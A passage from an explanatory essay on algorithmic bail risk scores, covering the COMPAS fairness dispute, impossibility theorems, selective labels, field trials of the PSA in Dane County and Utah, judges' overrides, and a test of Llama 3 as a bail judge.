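| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's case, since the gap in positive predictive value grows from four percentage points to six. Fewer than half of the white defendants who were flagged had a new arrest.

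ProPublica's other main claim is weaker. Using a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues object that the analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression instead uses three age bands, but these are also too coarse to capture how steeply the score falls through a person's early twenties. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger, so an effect of age could look like an effect of race.

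Chouldechova ran a similar check on people without a new arrest. The odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, charge and prior record. But she entered age as a linear term, so the same objection applies.

Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a tool uses race, although Black defendants receive more false positives whether or not it does. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) describes ProPublica's findings as "not validated". That may be fair for ProPublica's regression, but Barenstein reproduced the error rates.

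### Why both sides could be right

The two sides' figures are linked by arithmetic. The previous section's formula for correct and wrong flags used b for the base rate, s for the share of true cases flagged and q for the false positive rate. If v is the positive predictive value, rearranging that formula gives:

q = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If v and s are the same for two groups but b differs, q has to differ too. Suppose a tool detects 60 percent of true cases in each group, and 60 percent of its flags are right in each group:

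| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Would have no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

Group A has more people who would be arrested again, so the tool flags more of its members, and 40 percent of those flags are wrong. Group A also has fewer people who would have had no new arrest, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged, even though nobody has treated the group differently.

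A builder who wants equal false positive rates must either detect fewer true cases in Group A or accept flags that are right more often in one group than in the other. Under the first option, lowering Group A's false positive rate to 27 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags right would mean detecting only 40 percent of its true cases. Chouldechova estimated that in the Broward data the same change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to about 70 percent. Under the second option, if both groups had a 27 percent false positive rate and a 60 percent detection rate, a flag would be right 69 percent of the time in Group A and 60 percent in Group B. Chouldechova thinks the second option may be better in some cases.

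Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cutoff. They wanted three things at once: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who will have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who will not. Call those two averages x and y. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate, so:

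bx + (1 − b)y = b, which gives y = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but b is not, the equation can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of assigning risk, including a judge's estimate.

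### Which test answers which question

The tests disagree because they ask about different people. The figures here use Barenstein's corrected data.

| Test | Question | Broward result, Black and white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Does the same score mean the same risk? | Roughly yes |
| Predictive parity | Is a flag right equally often? | 55% and 49% |
| Equal false positive rates | Are people who will have no new arrest equally likely to get a flag? | 45% and 23% |
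| Equal false negative rates | Are people who will have a new arrest equally likely to escape a flag? | 28% and 49% |
| Statistical parity | Does the tool flag the same share of each group? | 57% and 32% |

Northpointe and Flores's team favour calibration or predictive parity, which suit a judge, who has to decide what a score means. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a 60 percent risk for one race and a 40 percent risk for another, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

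ProPublica emphasised false positive rates, which matter more to defendants. Someone who will not be arrested again has done nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person of another race. Chouldechova shows how unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a court jailed every flagged defendant for 30 days and released the rest, Black defendants in Broward with no new arrest would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, compared with seven for white defendants with no new arrest.

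Statistical parity has fewer supporters as a standard for bail scores. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue for one risk threshold for everyone. They assume a court wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm. If the court will accept five detentions to prevent one violent crime, it should detain people whose risk of committing one is at least 20 percent, whatever their race. Equal false positive rates would generally require separate thresholds, perhaps 20 percent for Black defendants and 10 percent for white defendants. The court would then release a Black defendant with a 15 percent risk and detain a white defendant with the same risk. It could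 prevent more violent crime with the same number of detentions by detaining the riskiest people first.

This is a strong argument if the risk estimates are accurate for both groups. They may not be, because the tool's builders never observed crime directly.

### When policing is unequal

Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 from each commit a crime. Police catch half of those people in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second, so the records show base rates of 15 and 10 percent. A score that reproduced those rates would pass a calibration test against those records, but it would wrongly rate the first neighbourhood as more dangerous. Applying a single threshold to both neighbourhoods would also be stricter on defendants from the first.

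This kind of error could be large, because many crimes go unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. Nobody can tell from the Broward data how much of the gap between Black and white base rates comes from policing and how much from behaviour. The formula for q is still correct, but the base rates people put into it may not match actual rates of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failure to appear.

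Heavier policing can also distort a bail score's inputs. Pollanen proves this for tools that count risk markers, such as past arrests or pending charges, and flag anyone with enough of them. In his theorem, the Surveillance Ceiling, he compares two groups with equal rates of violence. People who will be violent have the same chance of each marker in both groups, but among those who will not, markers are more common in the heavily policed group.

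Suppose a nonviolent person has a 15 percent chance of having each marker in the lightly policed group and a 35 percent chance in the heavily policed group. If the markers are independent and a flag requires all three, the chance of a wrong flag is 0.3 percent in the first group and 4.3 percent in the second. A little more than a twofold difference in markers becomes a roughly 13-fold difference in wrong flags. Because the tool detects violent people equally well in both groups, its likelihood ratio is lower for the heavily policed group at every threshold, and the best precision (positive predictive value) it can reach is also lower.

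Pollanen's illustration uses ten partly correlated markers and a 3 percent base rate. A flag is right 64 percent of the time in the lightly policed group and 11 percent in the heavily policed group. If violent people in the heavily policed group also pick up somewhat more markers, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The size of the gap is not realistic, since the lightly policed group's likelihood ratio is 57 and Pollanen puts the ratio for real tools at 2 to 6. It is more believable that flags would be right less often in the heavily policed group, because many bail tools add up points from criminal records.

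The evidence from COMPAS is suggestive at best. Pollanen found that Black defendants in Broward County had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. This pattern fits the theorem, but it would also appear if the groups' past behaviour differed. Pollanen does not claim to have shown that policing caused it.

The likelihood ratios in ProPublica's data also fit, at 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. Yet flags were right slightly more often for Black defendants, because their recorded base rate was higher. If heavier policing also raised that base rate, it would have made the tool look more precise for Black defendants while making it less able to distinguish the higher-risk from the lower-risk among them, a loss that checking positive predictive value alone would not reveal.

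### What reviews find

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which Sarah Desmarais and colleagues examined 11 studies of pretrial tools. The tools' predictive validity was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, but three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. The assessment used predictive parity, the usual measure in this field, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

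The racial difference in COMPAS's errors depends on the measure. ProPublica found that the score had a 62.5 percent chance of ranking two white defendants correctly and a 62.3 percent chance for two Black defendants. In the same county, the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Studies of other tools also reach different conclusions. In a study of 34,000 federal offenders described by ProPublica, Jennifer Skeem and Lowenkamp found higher average scores for Black offenders but did not attribute the difference to bias. A smaller study, of 532 men in a work-release programme, compared errors directly and found that another tool wrongly classified 43 percent of African Americans as high risk, against 28 percent of white men. A claim that a tool "works equally well" for all races is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure.

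### The cost of equal treatment

If Corbett-Davies and colleagues are right, a court that equalises error rates or flag rates must accept more crime, more detention or both. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), arguing that fairness constraints can correct for biased arrest data, so a score that predicts arrests less accurately does not necessarily predict crime less accurately.

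They begin with evidence of bias in the Broward scores. They compare people with similar recorded characteristics and estimate that being Black raises a person's risk score by 12 to 19 percent. This is better evidence than a raw gap in scores, but it depends on the data including every relevant characteristic, and ProPublica's data apparently lack most of the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire.

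They then trained a new model on the Broward COMPAS data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. This shows that a model can widen a gap in its training data. It is weak evidence that COMPAS did so, because the Broward data contain scores that COMPAS produced, and the data Northpointe used to develop COMPAS are private.

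Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted the model until it gave favourable labels to nearly equal shares of each group. Its accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black people and 5 percent for everyone else, but this seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own labels. A more useful check compared the model's predictions with actual new arrests. On that measure, total errors rose from 170 to 252 for Black people and from 151 to 172 for everyone else.

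The article does not label these errors consistently. It first defines a false negative as a risky person labelled low risk, but later treats a fall in false negatives as good for low-risk people. The later usage fits a model pushed towards low-risk labels. On that reading, wrong flags fell from 90 to 3 across both groups, while missed rearrests rose from 231 to 421. Having only 3 wrong flags suggests that the adjusted model flagged very few people at all.

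So the constraint did increase missed arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that arrests are the wrong measure, and they are right that an arrest is not a crime. But to show that the harm to public safety was small, they would need evidence that most of the 190 extra missed arrests involved no serious offence, and the data contain no measure of crime apart from arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues have the same problem when they estimate how much a constraint would reduce public safety.

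The argument is easier to defend if it claims only that a builder may be able to reduce a racial disparity with little loss of accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research showing that a prediction problem almost always has several models of about equal accuracy. Some of these may have smaller racial gaps than others, and a builder can look for one that does. The impossibility results rule out removing every disparity when base rates differ, but they do not show that an existing tool's gap is as small as possible.

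### Whether to use a score at all

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks the whole dispute draws attention from a larger question. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, he notes, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Regardless of how one race fares compared with another, someone could object that this fails to treat defendants as responsible for their own choices, or that defendants cannot effectively challenge a score they don't understand.

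A bail score can also have equal error rates and still treat defendants very badly. A court could close the gap in Broward County by wrongly flagging more white defendants, which would help nobody. At a 3 percent base rate, a violence flag could be wrong eight times out of nine for every race. Narayanan therefore regards fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, and opposes treating them as constraints.

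He does credit the fairness movement with some repairs. British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. ProPublica's count was also valuable, because without it few people outside Northpointe would have known how unevenly the false positives fell.

A court that rejects risk scores still has to decide whom to release, and judges who detain people they consider dangerous are also making predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to those predictions too. Judges' errors may fall more equally than a tool's, or less equally, but they are harder to audit because judges rarely write down a probability.

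## Testing whether a bail score improves judges' decisions

A bail score can predict new arrests reasonably well without improving a court's decisions, because the judge may already predict just as well or may pay the score little attention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether the score predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge working alone, and whether a judge who sees it decides better than one who does not. They compare these questions to the stages of drug testing. Researchers first check a drug's basic safety, then compare it with a placebo or the current treatment in a medium-sized trial, and only then measure how much it helps patients.

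Researchers can answer the first question with AUCs and error rates. The other two are harder because they depend on what would have happened if courts had decided differently.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose 100 defendants have the same high score. A judge releases 60 and jails 40, and 24 of the 60 are arrested again, a rate of 40 percent. Knowing whether the judge was right to jail the other 40 would require knowing how many of them would have been arrested again if released, but no record contains that number. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes under release are visible only for the people a judge released.

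The jailed defendants had the same scores as the released ones, but an analyst can't safely assume that they also had a 40 percent risk, because the judge saw more than the score. If the judge jailed people who had threatened a witness, their true risk might have been 70 percent, and the judge deserves credit for noticing. Their risk might have been no higher than anyone else's if the judge jailed them for looking sullen in court. The records of the 60 released defendants can't show which happened, because they would be the same in both cases.

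Judges also don't always base their decisions on predictions. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may be punishing a serious crime without expecting another. Bail is a better test than sentencing because the law limits what a judge may consider in bail decisions.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. Cases there reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average.

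In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge releases 700. An algorithm then picks the 200 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically jails them. That leaves 700 people released, as many as the strict judge released, and it is known whether each of them came to court. If 90 of these 700 missed court, compared with 130 of the strict judge's 700, the algorithm chose better. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the algorithm never released anyone the lenient judge had jailed.

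The strict judges did poorly on this kind of comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. Judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk defendants as risky when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that much of the variation from case to case was noise.

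The study's best-known figures come from simulations in which the algorithm makes every decision. In one, crime falls by up to 24.7 percent while the jailing rate stays the same. In the other, jailing falls by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. A court could not achieve both reductions in full.

Several assumptions lie behind the figures:

- "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, which were the main outcome in the study. Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, but the headline percentages are not estimates of violence prevented.
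- The algorithm would release some people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The records cannot show what those people would have done, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them.
- Judges and the algorithm need to want the same thing. The researchers checked whether a concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain the judges' choices, and the gains survived. Judges might have had other aims.
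- Someone has to follow the algorithm. No judge in the study saw its predictions, so the simulations answer the second question and leave the third open.

The algorithm was also more complex than the scores most courts use. It combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Its success is not evidence that a points table with nine factors would do as well.

Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, he estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when an algorithm replaced judges' decisions where they made those mistakes, but were mixed when it replaced every decision, depending on how much weight a court gives each kind of error. So there is good evidence that an algorithm could correct some decisions,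 and weaker evidence for letting it make all of them.

### What happened in Kentucky and Virginia

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky had risk predictions but no recommendations. According to Albright (2023), the state then began recommending that judges not set money bail in cases below a certain predicted risk. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 percentage points, about nine times as much.

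Albright found a much larger effect on a different measure, with recommendations to be lenient increasing lenient bail by 50 percent. The predictions had not changed, so the recommendations caused this effect. A court that tests a new score and a new recommendation together could easily credit the score with changes caused by the recommendation.

Both findings can be true. A defendant who would have paid $500 to leave jail benefits from bail without money, but counts as released either way. Lenient bail can therefore rise much more than releases do. The release figures also come from a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same period may have affected them.

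Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders they could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study of it by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence shrank over time. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures. Black offenders tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences.

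Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned offenders, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. That assumption fails if judges notice real signs of danger that the score leaves out.

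A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, led by Jodi Viljoen, found more favourable results, though her team rated the evidence as weak. Risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If half of defendants are jailed without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that about 39 percent are jailed with one. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk tool are also often trying to reduce jailing in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

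### The trial in Dane County

A randomized trial avoids that problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of the PSA that Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They believe it was the first randomized trial to test a risk score's effect on real criminal court decisions.

A clerk numbered the cases in sequence. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's own table. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer cases into either group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

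The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. Neither choice determines whether a defendant leaves jail, because some pay cash bail and go home, while some with a signature bond are held at the request of immigration officials or another court.

The published results cover 1,891 people from an early part of the trial, each counted at their first arrest in the study. Imai and Jiang's team found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

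In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) later examined whether the decisions became more accurate. They counted a decision as an error if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested again, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second kind of error can't be observed directly because of selective labels, but randomization makes it possible to measure how much its frequency changed.

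The reasoning is short. With random assignment, both groups should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond or cash bail:

Trouble-free people given a signature bond + trouble-free people given cash bail = all trouble-free people

The total is the same in both groups, so if the first number is 2 percentage points higher when the judge sees the PSA, the second must be 2 points lower. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in unnecessary cash bail without observing any such case.

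The counts for new arrests in the 2020 paper show how this works:

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

Unnecessary cash bail fell by 0.7 points, and signature bonds followed by an arrest fell by 1.1. Total errors therefore fell by just under 2 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and adjusting for each defendant's record, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. The results on missed court dates need extra caution because the earlier paper gives a rate of 29.4 percent and the later one 18 percent, for the same number of cases.

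The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout, slightly more than the 69.9 percent without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that judges who received the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge had not seen it.

Two features of the trial may have hidden an effect. The analysis treats the decision-maker as a single judge, so it cannot show whether the PSA helps some judges and hinders others. A judge who reads hundreds of PSA reports may also learn how the PSA weighs a record and apply that knowledge in cases without a report. Using only first arrests prevents a judge from remembering a defendant's earlier report, but not from learning in this way. However, the researchers found evidence consistent with their assumption that earlier cases did not influence later ones.

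### The score without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had if it had decided cases alone, which it never did in Dane County. They needed a range because, when the judge set cash bail against the PSA's advice, the records don't include what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. The records do include what defendants did when the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond instead.

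Following the PSA recommendation every time would have meant substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Whether that matters depends on how a court weighs this error against failing to impose cash bail on someone who is then arrested or misses court. For violent arrests, the judge did better as long as an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as the opposite error. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the PSA.

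This result differs from that of the New York study, in which an algorithm beat the judges, partly because the county's table recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it (in about 36 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent). When most defendants would cause no trouble, extra cash bail mostly adds errors, unless the people who receive it are very high-risk. Kleinberg and colleagues removed this effect by comparing the algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate. The Dane County result therefore partly reflects the strict cutoffs local officials chose, and a more lenient table using the same scores might have done better.

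The researchers also looked for cases in which seeing the PSA would help the judge. When the outcome was a new arrest, these were cases with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, plus a violence flag. Showing the PSA only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

### What a null result can miss

A trial that finds no significant effect may simply have been too small. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from rate p to rate r, each group needs about:

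n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test combined with the 80 percent chance of success.

| Change in the outcome | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 25% | about 1,250 |
| 30% to 28% | about 8,100 |
| 5% to 4% | about 6,700 |

The Dane County analysis had about 945 cases in each group. If the PSA had cut new arrests from 30 to 25 percent, the trial would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting it. For the accuracy of decisions about new arrests, a simple calculation from the raw counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 9 percentage points fewer errors to 5.5 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their own estimates relatively precise, and their adjustments may narrow this range, but it still includes effects that a court would care about.

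A fall of 5 points was also unlikely. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 points. If it changed the decision in about 6 percent of cases, new arrests could fall by 6 points at most, and only if every changed decision prevented an arrest. If one in five changed decisions prevented an arrest, new arrests would fall from 30 to 28.8 percent, and detecting that would take about 22,600 cases in each group.

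Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as "reasonably powered" and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial supports that conclusion, because it would have detected an effect large enough to count as a transformation, but it does not rule out a smaller effect from the PSA.

### A larger trial in Utah

The same research group ran a trial in four Utah counties and analyzed 9,855 first-arrest cases. *Triage Score*, the paper on the trial, explains that the setting differed from Dane County in ways that could make a score more influential. Imai and colleagues randomized by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges decided from a file on a screen, without a hearing or lawyers. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, for half the defendants, the PSA. Judges could also search online for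 a criminal record.

The paper's counts make it possible to set the two trials side by side:

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | about 5,040 | about 4,815 |
| PSA advice was release on recognizance | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge ordered release on recognizance | 75% | 74% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the advice | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

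The PSA's advice was about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but it was stricter than the judge in Dane County and far more lenient than the judges in Utah. Calling the tool "harsh" or "lenient" therefore means little without knowing what local judges would decide without it.

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendations about 6 percentage points more often in both trials. In Dane County, the changes in their decisions roughly cancelled out, leaving the release rate unchanged. In Utah, release on recognizance rose by 5.3 percentage points, mostly among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release. With groups this large, that increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

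Releasing more defendants does not necessarily mean that judges are making better decisions. Imai and colleagues warn that the raw figures cannot show whether the PSA improved decisions, because they do not include what would have happened if judges had released the people given cash bail. The Dane County results allow a partial answer. The share of all defendants who were released and not arrested again within two years rose from about 16.1 to 20.6 percent, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 4.5 percentage points. The share who were released and arrested again rose from about 2.2 to 3.0 percent.

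Total errors therefore fell by more than 3 points if both kinds count equally. But about 16 of every 100 extra releases ended in a new arrest, which is close to the overall rate of new arrests among defendants in the group without the PSA. Judges might have got a similar result by releasing a few more people at random. The margin of error is wide, so the PSA may have helped them choose somewhat safer people, but the evidence that it made them more lenient is stronger than the evidence that it helped them judge risk. Greater leniency could be reason enough for a court to use the PSA if it thinks it sets cash bail too often.

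### When judges override the advice

Courts keep a judge in charge partly because they hope the judge will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges do this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial risk score.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the advice only because she prefers to release more people will do as well as the algorithm on this test. A judge who overrides it because she thinks it is wrong about particular people will do better or worse, depending on whether she is right.

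Selective labels are a problem here too, because the algorithm would release some people the judge jailed, and no one observed how they would have behaved if released. The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate this. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent. Extending the line suggests 14 percent if judges released everyone. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending the line and several definitions of misconduct, and got similar results.

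On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides no better than random choices. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so only about six beat the algorithm, and descriptions of what those six have in common are only suggestive.

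A court could not easily have identified these judges in advance. They were similar to the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm's advice about as often, and for defendants with similar records. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

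Angelova and colleagues found several signs of this:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the case, which predict more.
- They set money bail more often. The stronger judges were more likely to order treatment for addiction or counselling for mental health problems.
- After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. Misconduct did not detectably change.
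- In a survey about setting money bail, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

Forbidding overrides would therefore prevent the few judges who improve on the algorithm from doing so, while allowing them freely would let most judges make its results worse. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering. A court could also measure how each judge's overrides turn out and share the results with that judge, though a judge with few cases might wait years for a reliable figure.

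### Over-reliance and disregard

Field evidence mostly shows judges discounting risk scores. Critics often worry about the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's advice even when other information should outweigh it. Kentucky's judges made less than half of the possible change in release, Virginia's paid less attention to the tool over time, and Utah's imposed cash bail on most of the people for whom the PSA recommended release. Advice also had modest effects in laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed. In one, participants who saw the advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm alone.

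Judges give the advice some weight. In the city Angelova studied, release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants just above and below that score have almost the same risk, so the sharp drop means the recommendation itself affected whether some of them were released. Albright found similar evidence in Kentucky.

High agreement between a judge and the score is also poor evidence of over-reliance. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time without seeing it. To detect over-reliance, researchers would need to look at cases in which the advice is wrong and the judge has good reason to know it. A court-wide average cannot show whether judges rely too much on the score in a few serious cases, such as when nobody checks a miscalculated score because the printout looks authoritative.

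### A language model as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether a large language model could do better than the PSA. They told Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to act as a judge in Dane County. For each defendant, they gave it the facts that go into the PSA and instructed it to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates, new crime and violence. It had to choose cash bail or release and give a reason.

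Llama 3's decisions were harsher than the human judge's. They would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail for both men and women, and for both white and non-white defendants. They did not clearly miss fewer people who went on to cause trouble.

The test is weak evidence of what language models can do now, because it used Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The design also gave the model little chance to show an advantage. A language model can read free text, such as the officer's account of the arrest, but this one was given only the PSA's inputs. The instructions also called for cash bail when the risks were "too high", without defining the term. A different threshold in the prompt might have made the model more lenient without making it any better at distinguishing riskier defendants from less risky ones.

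A fairer test would give a current model the same file as the judge and compare their decisions when both set cash bail at the same rate. It would also have to check whether the model's stated reasons influenced its choices, because a fluent explanation could make a judge trust a recommendation more than its accuracy justifies.

### Asking what bail would change

All these comparisons are based on what a defendant would do if released, and leave out what the defendant would do under cash bail. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score that includes both. It adds a "safe" type to the three types of defendant described earlier, and assigns a loss to each decision for each type. The losses in this table are invented: 10 for a new arrest, 1 for imposing cash bail, and a further 1 for imposing it on someone who would have had no new arrest without it.

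| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 0 | 2 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10 | 1 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 12 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 10 | 11 |

Cash bail is the better choice only for the preventable type. The backlash type might include someone who loses a job while in jail and then steals.

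Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because each defendant gets only one decision. The costs in the table avoid this problem because they add up from separate parts. Call the chance of a new arrest r₀ on release and r₁ under cash bail. For a group of similar defendants, the average costs are:

Release = 10 × r₀

Cash bail = 1 + 10 × r₁ + 1 × (1 − r₀)

Both formulas use only the two chances, and researchers can estimate each chance from the people who received the corresponding decision. They don't need to know how many defendants belong to each type.

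Suppose two groups both have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest if released. In the first group, cash bail would cut that chance to 10 percent, so the loss from cash bail is 2.6, compared with 4 from release. In the second, cash bail would cut it only to 38 percent, so the loss from cash bail is 5.4, and release is still 4. A court minimizing these losses would set cash bail for the first group and release the second, although a risk score would rate both groups the same.

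With only two possible decisions, a court could get the same results by choosing suitable ordinary losses. The approach adds more when there are several options. Utah's judges could choose release, low bail, high bail or detention without bail, and the same person might be preventable under one and hopeless under another.

The estimates rest on the strong assumption that, among defendants whose files look the same, those given cash bail don't differ in any hidden way from those released. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts, because judges never met the defendants and the researchers obtained the files. They used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data they could adjust for. Hidden differences would be much harder to rule out in courts where the judge sees the defendant and hears from lawyers.

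Imai and colleagues offer a framework for evaluating decisions and looking for better rules. They acknowledge that they have not built a triage score for any court. To use the framework, officials would have to write down how much an unnecessary night in jail matters compared with a new arrest. Courts already make that trade-off whenever they choose a cutoff, but they rarely have to quantify it.

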